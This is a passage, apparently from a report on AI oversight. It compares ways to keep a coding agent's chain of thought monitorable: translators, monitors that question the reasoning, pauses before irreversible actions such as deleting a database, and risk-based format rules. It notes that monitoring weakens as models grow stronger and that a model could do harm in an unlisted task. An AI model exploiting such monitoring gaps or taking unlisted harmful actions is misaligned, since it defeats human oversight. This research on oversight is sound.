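No option in the table preserves all three, but a developer can combine several. A coding agent could reason freely, a translator could explain the finished program to its user, and a monitor could read the original CoT and ask follow-up questions about anything suspicious. Before an action the agent can't undo, such as deleting a database, the harness would have to pause and ask.

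Options that leave the reasoning alone would be most valuable if imposed formats do reduce performance more in stronger models, because these options avoid that loss. But they may become less informative as models improve. A translator has to interpret the solver's reasoning, which gets harder if the solver is much stronger. OpenAI's published test of follow-up questions used models from 2025, whose CoTs were more informative than Astra's, so it doesn't show how much the method would reveal about a model that writes very little.

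A developer could also decide when to require the format based on the risk of the task instead of the competence of the model. Suppose the format lowers a strong model's score by five points, and the developer requires it only for the 4% of tasks that involve payments or access to sensitive systems. The average loss across all tasks is then 0.2 points. But someone has to identify the risky tasks in advance, and a model could do harm in a task that nobody had listed.
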